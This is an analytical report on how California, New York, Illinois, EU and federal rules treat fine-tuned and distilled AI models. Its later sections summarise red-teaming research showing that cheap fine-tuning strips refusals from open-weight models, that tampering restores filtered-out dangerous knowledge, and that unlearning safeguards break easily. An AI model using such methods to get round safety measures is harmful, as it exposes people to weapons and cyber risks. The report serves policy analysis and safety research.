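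The bill didn't define "controlled", but the term is easy to apply in some cases. If a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can delete the resulting copy and therefore controls it, even though the customer chose the data. A copy that a stranger has downloaded is outside the developer's control. It is harder to classify a copy that a corporate customer runs on its own machines under a licence the developer can cancel. The developer has a legal right to stop the customer from using it but may have no technical means of doing so.

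### A gap in the wording

The definition of a fine-tuned derivative appears to contain a serious mistake. The fine-tuning had to use no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, so the definition excluded any copy fine-tuned for $10 million or less. This interpretation rests on the wording alone. No court ever interpreted the bill, and commentators in 2024 read it differently.

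At $2 per chip-hour, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so only copies fine-tuned with between roughly 7 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 operations would have counted as fine-tuned derivatives. For a model with a trillion weights, the lower figure means training on another 1.2 trillion tokens, and very few people fine-tune on that scale. A company could have spent $5.6 million, the cost of DeepSeek's V3 training run, on fine-tuning a covered model without producing a fine-tuned derivative.

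The table compares the final text with the version of July 2024, which had only the compute limit.

| Operations used in fine-tuning | Price per chip-hour | Cost | July 2024 text | Final text, taken literally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | $2 | $139,000 | Derivative | Neither |
| 5 × 10^24 | $2 | $6.9 million | Derivative | Neither |
| 2 × 10^25 | $2 | $28 million | Derivative | Derivative |
| 4 × 10^25 | $2 | $56 million | New covered model | New covered model |
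| 4 × 10^25 | $0.30 | $8.3 million | New covered model | Neither |

The range would have narrowed as computing became cheaper. At $1 per chip-hour it would have started at about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, and below 48 cents it would have disappeared. Mowshowitz expected 3 × 10^25 operations to cost less than $10 million by January 2027. His date was probably too early, but if he had been right, no amount of fine-tuning could have met both conditions unless the agency raised the compute limit.

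The drafters most likely added the same phrase to two definitions that needed opposite ones. In the definition of a new covered model, "exceeds ten million dollars" keeps small fine-tuners out, as Calvin described. The definition of a derivative was supposed to cover everything below that threshold, so it should have included copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations *or* for no more than $10 million. The drafters also indexed the sum to inflation in the first definition but not in the second, which suggests that nobody looked closely at how the two fitted together.

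### Whether other provisions filled the gap

A court that wanted the bill to cover cheaply fine-tuned copies could have done so in several ways, most simply by using the category for copies combined with other software. Model weights are almost always used with other software, so a fine-tuned copy inside a chat program would count as a combination, whatever the fine-tuning had cost. This reading would make the $10 million condition nearly pointless, and courts usually try to give every part of a law some effect. But courts would also have had to interpret the bill liberally to achieve its purposes, and excluding the most common way of making a model dangerous would do little to serve those purposes.

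A lawyer could also have argued that "the cost of which" referred to the limit of 3 × 10^25 operations, not to the amount the fine-tuner actually used. At $2 per chip-hour, that limit would cost $42 million, so the condition would be met and all fine-tuning below the limit would count. This reading fits the bill's purpose better than its language, because the same phrase appears in the definition of a covered model, where it most naturally means the cost of the computing power actually used.

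The duty to assess post-training modifications filled much of the gap. The bill required a developer's protocol to describe in detail how its tests assessed the risks of these modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning of any size. The developer of an open-weight model would therefore have had to consider what someone could do to it for $90, even if the result was not legally a derivative.

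The release ban probably covered the same danger, because it applied if there was an unreasonable risk that the covered model itself would "materially enable" a critical harm. If a terrorist carries out an attack using a cheaply altered copy of a model, the original has arguably enabled the attack, because the copy would not exist without it.

The gap would have mattered more for versions that the developer made and kept under its own control. Suppose a company spends $3 million fine-tuning its released model for virology and offers the new version to customers. The literal definition would not have covered that version, so the company would not have had to secure it, be able to shut it down or report incidents involving it. In June, the committee had closed a similar loophole that let developers escape the bill by copying their own models. The category for combined software would again have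 weakened the company's best defence, because the company would be selling a finished service rather than bare weights.

SB 1047's definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that was publicly available elsewhere. A covered model or a derivative did not count as another source, but a cheaply fine-tuned copy was arguably neither. Once somebody had posted such a copy without safeguards, the original developer could have argued that the dangerous answers were now public. A judge would probably have resisted this argument, but the bill's wording supports it.

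### How commentators read the definition

Everyone seems to have assumed that the original developer remained responsible for cheaply fine-tuned copies. Mowshowitz, who had read the bill in full, said so in his guide. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, reported that responsibility would "rest on the original model" if fine-tuning cost less than $10 million. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* described a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model, and Calvin's overview discussed only what the new $10 million threshold meant for the fine-tuner.

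The law firms' summaries varied. Foley correctly described the July text, in which all fine-tuning below the compute limit produced a derivative. After the August change, Pillsbury still listed fine-tuned models as derivatives without mentioning a minimum cost. An overview on the legal site JD Supra mentioned only unmodified copies and copies modified in ways other than fine-tuning. This was closer to the literal effect of the text, though nothing in the overview indicated that the omission was deliberate.

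*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) sets out the definition accurately, including the $10 million condition. It italicizes "less than" before the compute limit but does not discuss the cost. Since the paper is about loopholes, this is some evidence that the problem was easy to miss. The drafters do not appear to have noticed it either, since the condition stayed in the bill through further amendments on 22 August and was still there when the legislature voted.

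### The dispute over open-weight models

Critics said that the bill would make open-weight developers responsible for changes they could not prevent. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, argued in April that the bill ignored the "AI value chain", in which one company trains a model and many others adapt it. The chamber wanted the user who intended the harm to be liable. The final bill instead voided contract terms that shifted liability for a developer's violations to people who used its model. An open-weight licence could still have prohibited misuse, but it could not have transferred the developer's liability to people who downloaded the weights.

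In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), an investor in open-source AI companies, claimed more broadly that because some derivatives had no minimum size, anyone who modified a covered model "in any way will be subject to the law". The firm was right that there was no minimum, but its conclusion didn't follow. The duties covered derivatives, but only those who met the bill's definition of a developer would have had to carry them out. A start-up that gave a covered model a new tool would have created a derivative without becoming a developer.

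The firm had a stronger case when it warned that start-ups could suddenly lose a model they relied on if the Attorney General had it shut down. Wiener's August amendments removed the explicit references to shutdown and deletion as remedies, though a court could still have ordered a developer to stop.

Other opponents worried more about incentives than about liability. A letter published by House Science Committee Democrats warned that the bill would encourage companies to keep their models closed, although openness was important for transparency and safety. Reason, a libertarian magazine, cited federal advice from July 2024 against immediately restricting the release of weights for the largest systems.

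Supporters replied that a developer had to take reasonable care, not guarantee safety. They said it did not have to shut down copies it didn't control. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said this limit would exempt most open-source models from the shutdown duty. Supporters also said a developer would be responsible for a harm only if its own acts had caused or materially enabled it. In Calvin's example, a malicious user turns a safe model into a dangerous one. If that user could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer would not have enabled the harm.

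Calvin's example is less reassuring than it seems. A covered model cost more than $100 million to train, and few attackers could build anything like it. So in practice the exclusion would have helped mainly when the attacker already had access to an equally useful model that the bill didn't cover.

Supporters were right that the bill didn't ban open-weight models or make their developers liable for every misuse, but critics were right that it would have affected open and closed developers differently. Suppose two companies train equally capable models that could help someone make a pathogen, and both train their models to refuse such requests. The company that keeps its weights private can still step in when someone misuses the model, so it may be able to reduce the risk to a reasonable level. The company that publishes its weights must assume that someone will remove the refusals. If the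 model is dangerous enough without them, the company may be able to comply only by keeping the weights private.

Mowshowitz accepted this consequence. He argued that if a company could not take reasonable care and still publish a model, the problem lay in its plans, not in the bill. He also pointed out that if any fine-tuning ended the original developer's responsibility, a company could add safeguards that were trivial to remove and have no further duties. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, which discussed an earlier version, likewise concluded that the bill would in effect prevent the open release of models with hazardous capabilities. It considered this trade reasonable because nobody can reverse a release, but not clear-cut, because openness might sometimes be worth the added danger.

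The final bill left some room for that argument because it prohibited only "unreasonable" risks, and courts normally weigh an activity's benefits when they decide whether a risk is reasonable. A developer could have cited the benefits to researchers and small companies that would use its weights. This would have helped its case somewhat if the added danger was small or uncertain, but very little if tests had shown that a cheaply altered copy could help someone start an epidemic.

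## Modified and distilled models in later laws

SB 1047 sorted the copies and altered versions of a covered model into classes and made the original developer responsible for most of them. The American laws that followed have no term like "covered model derivative". They apply to a modified model only if it is a frontier model, and they impose duties on the person who modified it only if that person is a "frontier developer", which is often not the case even when the model qualifies. The European Commission instead compares the computing power used for the modification with that used for the original. New York also had a rule for distilled models, which its legislators repealed about three months after the governor signed it.

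### Adding up the compute

SB 53 counts the original training run, any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and "other material modifications" toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make successful approaches more likely. Developers rely on it heavily to improve models' programming and reasoning.

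Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then spends 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so SB 53 covers the model. If only the first run counted, the company could stay outside the law by moving more of the computation to the later stages.

A company's duties can also begin before it reaches the computing threshold. The definition that Counsel Stack reproduces includes a developer that has started training a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. A company that plans both stages in advance is therefore a frontier developer as soon as the first run starts.

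Because the count is cumulative, every fine-tuned version of a model whose original run exceeded 10^26 operations is also a frontier model, no matter who fine-tuned it or how little computing that took. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by what a frontier model might do in an incident, so a disaster caused by a copy that someone else altered can count. The law's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for modification. A large developer that publishes its weights should therefore consider what other people might turn the model into, although this isn't on the list of topics for its safety framework.

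### Whether a light fine-tuner is covered

Suppose a hospital spends $50,000 fine-tuning an open-weight model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, and at the chip speed used earlier for training costs, this buys 25,000 chip-hours, or about 3.6 × 10^22 operations. The fine-tuned model is a frontier model because of the original run, and the hospital has trained it, at least in the sense that fine-tuning is a kind of training.

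The hospital is still not a frontier developer, because SB 53 also requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount of computing power on the model. The hospital has used less than a two-thousandth of that amount.

If the threshold included the original run, as a lawyer could argue, the other company's operations would count toward the hospital's total. A student who fine-tuned the model over a weekend would then also be a frontier developer, and the words "the person has used" would have almost no effect. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's alert on New York's version, advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether doing so brings them under the law. This is prudent for a company planning a very large training run, but the definition excludes nearly everyone else.

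The same wording also leaves a gap when unconnected companies each do part of the training. If one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and another adds 5 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model under the cumulative count, but neither company has used 10^26 operations itself. Read literally, the law covers a model with no frontier developer, so nobody has to publish anything about it.

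A company that is already a frontier developer because of its own models must publish a report before deploying a substantially modified version of "an existing frontier model", a phrase that isn't limited to models the company originally trained. If such a company did exactly what the hospital did and offered the result to the public, it might have to publish a report even though the hospital would not.

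New York's 2026 amendment, in the State Senate's version of the bill, copies both California definitions almost word for word. Illinois copied the cumulative count, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms is in the enacted law. Illinois's definition of a frontier developer is slightly looser. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill defines one as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". It omits the words "the person has used", which helps the argument that the computing power from the original training run counts towards a fine-tuner's total. The more natural reading is still that only the computing power a person uses themselves counts. Thompson Coburn tells businesses in *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) that the law is not aimed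 at the AI tools most of them build or customise in-house.

Both New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group acting in concert. This would cover two companies that had planned to split a training run, but not two companies acting independently.

### Reporting a model that has changed

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an older one (quoted in Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). New York and Illinois impose the same duty.

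None of the three laws defines "substantially". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out this gap in the Illinois act. Instead, a large developer must describe in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, and must then follow its own test. Two companies could therefore make the same change to similar models and lawfully reach different answers.

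The laws also have no rule for cumulative changes. A developer might release ten updates in a year, none of them substantial by its own test, and end up with a model very different from the one it reported on. The laws count the total compute across all ten updates but don't require the developer to compare the last version with the first.

A new report may contain no evidence about danger, because a frontier developer with $500 million or less in annual revenue has to give only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

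The U.S. House of Representatives text of the federal FRONTIER Act does define a substantial modification, as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The examples are letting customers fine-tune a model, publishing its weights and adding a new feature. The definition is somewhat circular, since a developer needs to know whether a change calls for an assessment before it can tell whether the change is substantial. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to write proper criteria.

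Including the release of weights improves on the state laws. If a company offers a model through its own servers and later publishes the weights, the model hasn't changed, so it is hard to call the published copy a "modified version". But the company has given up its ability to watch for misuse and cut off users.

The definition concerns how a developer deploys a model, so it fits retraining badly. A company could retrain a model heavily, offer it through the same service on the same terms, and argue that its deployment had not changed. The same term appears in the bill's rule for counting compute, where it makes little sense because publishing weights takes no training. The drafters seem to have taken California's sentence about compute and later defined one of its phrases in a way that suits a different part of the bill.

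The FRONTIER Act counts compute cumulatively, as the states do, and its definition of a frontier developer resembles the looser one in Illinois. The Act has no separate rule for people who modify someone else's model.

### New York's distillation clause

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. According to the text from the New York State Senate, it also covered a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" if computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4 percent of the 10^26 threshold.

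The bill defined knowledge distillation as any "supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". In supervised learning, a model learns from examples of the right answer, so the clause might not have applied if a developer used the larger model only to grade the smaller one's attempts during reinforcement learning.

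The requirement of similar capabilities would have been harder to apply. A distilled model might match its parent in virology and be much worse at everything else, and the bill didn't specify whether that was similar enough. The clause also covered only models distilled directly from a large frontier model. A further model distilled from one of those did not count, because the parent had to meet the 10^26 test itself.

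The developer of a distilled model would often have had no duties under the bill, even if the model met the definition of a frontier model. The bill's requirements applied to a "large developer", meaning a person who had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A start-up that distilled one model for $6 million would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. In practice, the clause applied mainly to the smaller, cheaper versions that the biggest companies make of their own models.

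Counting distilled models as frontier models could also have affected the original developer when someone else did the distilling. A large developer had to describe how it would test whether people could use its model "to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Because a distilled model that cost more than $5 million was a frontier model, the developer had to consider distillation by others. The same provision covered other people's modifications and combinations with other software, much as SB 1047 had done.

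The March 2026 amendment removed the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test from New York's law, which Cooley describes as part of bringing the state into line with California. A distilled model is now covered only if it meets the general threshold of 10^26 operations, which hardly any small model will.

The change also affects the developer of the parent model. A fine-tuned copy of a frontier model is still a frontier model, so harm from it can fall within the definition of catastrophic risk. If a distilled model below the threshold helped someone make a nerve agent, none of the three state laws would cover that model, even if it had learned the method from one they do cover.

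### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act doesn't specify when a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a "provider", its term for the company responsible for a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission considers it an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

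For further training on text, this is really a rule about the amount of text. Fine-tuning doesn't normally change the number of weights, so the weights cancel out of the usual formula for training compute:

modification compute ÷ original compute = new tokens ÷ original tokens

Someone who modifies the largest Llama 3.1 model, which was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, would become a provider after training it on more than 5.2 trillion additional tokens, a third of the original amount. The Commission says it chose a fraction over a fixed limit because a given amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat people who modify large models more strictly.

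If the modifier can't reasonably be expected to know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for any other general-purpose model.

The fallback can be far stricter than the main rule. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, a third of the original compute is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, which would cost roughly $93 million at $2 per chip-hour. Reaching the fallback threshold for the same model would cost less than $5 million. A modifier could therefore take on duties only because the original developer kept its figures secret.

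If a modifier crosses the threshold, the Commission requires its technical documentation to cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and summary of training data to cover only the new data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the original provider may have to comply as well.

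The one-third rule doesn't apply to a provider's own changes. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final version makes this explicit. Anything the provider does to the model after the main training run, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle, and if the model has systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing it throughout. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service, control over the weights helps determine whether the customer or the provider counts as the modifier.

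The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the one-third criterion, which it describes as forward-looking. It doesn't appear to have revised the rule since July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the contents it describes match the 2025 text, and none of the AI Act amendments it lists changes the rule.

A distilled model trained from scratch is a new model, so the ordinary thresholds apply to it. The Commission counts the compute used to generate training data that isn't publicly accessible, including answers the developer discarded, but it excludes the compute used to train the parent model.

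Counting the computation used to generate training data can determine whether a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, all generated by a larger model. The training takes 4.2 × 10^24 operations. If the larger model uses 100 billion weights for each token, at about two operations per weight, generating the tokens takes another 2 × 10^24, and the total is well below the 10^25 threshold. If the company has the larger model generate three versions of every answer and keeps the best, generation takes 6 × 10^24 operations and the total rises to 1.02 × 10^25, just above the threshold. The American laws have no clear rule on whether to count generation at all.

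### Four cases compared

The table applies each set of rules to four changes to the same model, which a very large developer trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The people making the changes are outsiders who have never trained a frontier model.

The $50,000 fine-tune uses an open-weight copy. The reinforcement-learning run costs $20 million and takes about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, or 7 percent of the original compute. The distilled model is the 70-billion-weight model from the last example, with one version of each answer, and costs about $5.8 million to train. The agent is an unmodified copy of the model that someone has connected to a web browser and a program for running code.

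| Law or bill | $50,000 fine-tune | $20 million of reinforcement learning | Distilled model | Agent with added tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Original developer had to consider such changes before release | Original developer; the result was a derivative | Nobody | Original developer; the result was a derivative |
| New York's 2025 bill | Original developer had to test for dangerous modification | Same | Original developer had to test for it; the distiller had no duties unless it had spent over $100 million on frontier models | Original developer had to test for dangerous combinations |
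| SB 53, New York's 2026 law and Illinois | Original developer, but only as part of its general risk assessment | Same | Nobody | Original developer, but only as part of its general risk assessment |
| EU guidelines (2025) | Original provider | Original provider; the modifier instead becomes a provider if it can't know or estimate the original compute | Distiller has documentation duties, but needn't test for systemic risk unless the Commission designates the model | Original provider; the builder may have separate duties for the finished product |
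| FRONTIER Act (introduced 2026) | Original developer's general assessment; a new one if it publishes the weights of a model already in use | Original developer's general assessment | Nobody | Original developer's general assessment; a new one may be necessary if it adds the tools itself |

In Europe, whether someone who modifies a model through reinforcement learning becomes a provider also depends on the size of the original model. A third of Llama 3.1's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, so the same $20 million run on that model would make the modifier a provider.

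The European answers for the low-compute fine-tune and the agent are less certain than the table suggests, because the one-third figure is only an indication. A fine-tune that removed a model's refusals might significantly change its systemic risk while using almost no compute, and the guidelines could be read to allow treating the person who did it as a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes that reading much harder to support, since it says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one-third. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

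### Models that nobody has to test

Under the American measures in the table, an outsider never has to test the version it made. At most, the original developer has to consider such versions in advance, and the state laws require even this only if that developer has more than $500 million in revenue. If a well-funded laboratory with no revenue publishes its model's weights, nobody has to assess the danger of the original or anything made from it. The same is true of the model that two strangers trained in turn.

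The best reason to leave out small modifiers is that there are very many of them and almost all are harmless. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that many European businesses only modify existing models and "should not be unduly burdened" for small changes. The company that trained the original model is also much better placed to test for dangerous abilities than, for example, a hospital that modifies it.

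A duty on small modifiers would also fail to constrain the people it was meant for, because someone who removes a model's refusals to build a weapon won't publish a transparency report. The rule would mostly bind people who were never going to cause harm. It might still reach those who alter models openly and post them for others to use, but they can post anonymously or from another country.

This is a good reason to put the duty on the original developer, as New York's 2025 bill explicitly did. The current state laws only imply that duty through their definitions of "deploy" and "catastrophic risk". A developer could read those definitions narrowly and test only the version it releases. Adding other people's modifications to the list of framework topics would fix this without giving the hospital any duties.

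The argument for leaving out the $20 million run is much weaker. A company that can spend this much on training can pay for some tests, and only it knows what it is training the model to do. The original developer finished its assessment before the run began and may never hear about it. The Commission justifies its rule partly by arguing that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change a model's risks. That seems right, but the provider probably can't foresee the results of a $90 million programme any better than those of a $95 million one.

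A lower limit for modifications would make more sense, and two existing figures are roughly the same. New York's $5 million floor for distilled models works out to 3.6 × 10^24 operations, and the European fallback for models with systemic risk is 3.3 × 10^24. The similarity is probably a coincidence, but a limit in that range would exclude nearly every business that adapts a model for its own use, and the companies above it could afford to test.

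Distilled models are the hardest to cover fairly. A distilled model can have much of its parent's ability with a small fraction of the compute, so a compute threshold is especially likely to miss it. But a regulator may struggle to prove where a model learned something, especially because so much web text now comes from other models. A rule for distilled models alone would also treat two equally dangerous small models differently if one was trained on a larger model's outputs and the other on textbooks. The European Commission's power to designate a model based on its abilities avoids both problems, though someone must first identify the model.

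## How far a cheap modification can change a model's danger

SB 1047 and the European guidelines both treat a change to a model as minor unless it uses a great deal of computing power. That threshold makes sense only if changes below it rarely make a model much more dangerous. A change can remove the model's refusals, so that it gives harmful answers it was already able to give, or it can add an ability the model lacked. Researchers have removed refusals with little computing power from practically every open-weight model they have tried. How much ability a change will add is harder to predict, because it depends on the task and on how much of the model's potential the original developer has already realized.

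### Removing refusals

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models and searched for the most damaging version of each. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. A result counted only if the tampered model kept at least 90 percent of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

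At least one kind of tampering pushed every one of the 21 models above 0.74, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against attacks. The condition about general ability matters because tampering can damage a model. A model that complies with every request but can no longer answer chemistry questions correctly would look harmful on a test of refusals, but it would be little help to someone planning a poisoning.

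Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even a fine-tuning attack lasting thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples.) At $2 per chip-hour, $50 buys about 3.6 × 10^19 operations, roughly a millionth of the limit SB 1047 set for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken a model's refusals as a side effect, so a hospital that trains a model on clinical notes might weaken them without noticing.

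### OpenAI's worst-case test

A model without refusals can still do only as much harm as its abilities allow. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with real expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They removed the refusals and trained the model further with OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods, using biology problems and a web browser for the biology version and hacking exercises for the cybersecurity version.

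They compared the results with those of three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3) and o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other tests. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it was about level with o3 on average and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

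Most of the modified model's improvement in biology came from the loss of refusals and the use of the browser. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified one beat the human experts. Those two scores alone could overstate how much expertise fine-tuning added. The modified model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that task.

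In cybersecurity, the extra training raised scores on professional-level exercises only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. Neither model completed any of the five practice networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general problems such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field.

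OpenAI was testing its own product, which it wanted to release. But few attackers could match its training methods, so the test was more demanding than most outsiders could have run. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly little data and simple tools, and that further training on the biology texts OpenAI had filtered out might have achieved more. They also left the rival open models unmodified, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

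The larger limitation is that the result applies to one model from 2025. OpenAI said training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, or roughly 3 × 10^24 operations at the chip speed used earlier. That is about 3 percent of the American threshold, so the study doesn't show what someone could do with a model large enough to be covered by those laws.

Open-weight models have also improved since. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint evaluation by the British and American government testing institutes of a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations, so an attacker would have had few refusals to remove. The simulated network that Kimi K3 attacked differed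 from OpenAI's practice networks, but the contrast with gpt-oss is still striking. As far as Casper and colleagues knew, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

### Tools, prompts and repeated attempts

Researchers had tried to put a number on cheap improvements before OpenAI's study. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, asked how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement:

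compute-equivalent gain = compute an unimproved model would need for the same score ÷ compute actually used in training

Most of the techniques surveyed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20, while the fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training. In one case, a model with 6.7 billion weights was fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, using about 0.1 percent of its original training compute. It then outperformed GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had been trained with about 20 times as much compute.

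With a gain of 5, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would do as well on the relevant task as one trained with 10^26. If the improvement took 1 percent of the original compute, it would add 2 × 10^23 operations, and the total would stay far below the American threshold.

These figures are now mostly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had low confidence in individual estimates. The gains were also often narrow. One technique improved instruction following by a factor of more than 3,900 but gave no gain on many other tests. Developers have since built several of the techniques into their models, including tool use and step-by-step reasoning, so an outsider can't get the same improvement by adding them again.

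A newer measurement suggests that some cheap gains remain. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) started with an open-weight model that solved 58 percent of a set of hacking exercises written for high-school students. With eight chip-hours, costing less than $36, they raised its score to more than 80 percent, a relative gain of more than 40 percent. The largest gain came from revising the agent's instructions, without changing the weights.

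Part of that gain reflects extra attempts, which a real target may not allow. A login page may lock after a few failures, whereas someone looking for flaws in their own copy of a program can retry as often as they like. The exercises were also easy. OpenAI's researchers found much less room for improvement in gpt-oss, probably because it had already been trained extensively as an agent. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve three-quarters of them.

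Improvements that involve no training don't count towards any of the compute thresholds that *Beyond Training* (2026) compares.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer that can't make a model's refusals last can try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, after removing documents about potentially dangerous biology from some of the training sets. Their stricter filter removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on that biology and about as well on unrelated subjects.

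The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards that developers add after training. By the usual formula, the attack took about 1.3 × 10^19 operations (6 × 6.9 × 10^9 parameters × 3.05 × 10^8 tokens), less than 0.1% of the compute used to train the original model. The attack ran for about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $70 at $2 per chip-hour.

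The best result in this field is resistance to about $70 worth of computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this isn't much, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think good data may be the real obstacle, because other researchers spent more than $200,000 making the fairly harmless biology data and tests the study used. If they are right, a compute threshold leaves out the most expensive part of the attack, but nobody yet knows how much of an obstacle the data would be.

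A filtered model could still answer dangerous questions when given a document containing the answer. A second safeguard helped with this, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text or trying to comply with harmful requests. The tests used multiple-choice questions, and the models were weaker than others of their size.

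Removing only some of the biology data from a model's training set may not make the model any worse at biology. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss, and the model did about as well on biology as a comparable one trained without the cut.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They used ordinary medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. For the largest model, restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much fine-tuning data as it did after a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. But the larger the model, the smaller the share of its original training compute an attacker needed. If this trend continues, the European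 one-third rule will become increasingly lenient toward people who modify the largest models, because its threshold is a fixed fraction of the original compute.

Other safeguards have done worse. Developers of tamper-resistant models often report that their models withstand thousands of training steps, but Casper and colleagues found that the best had lasted only several hundred in other researchers' tests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that further training on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading unlearning methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists the real-world effectiveness of such protections as a gap in the evidence.

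### What smaller models learn from larger ones

Distillation can pass on considerable ability, but unevenly. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights on worked answers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Its score on primary-school word problems rose from under 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent. On harder competition problems, its score rose from 1 percent to between 12 and 16 percent. Training on plain questions and answers had already brought that score to 11 percent. A starting score near zero suggests that the small model was partly failing to set out its answers properly, so some of the gain may reflect ability it already had.

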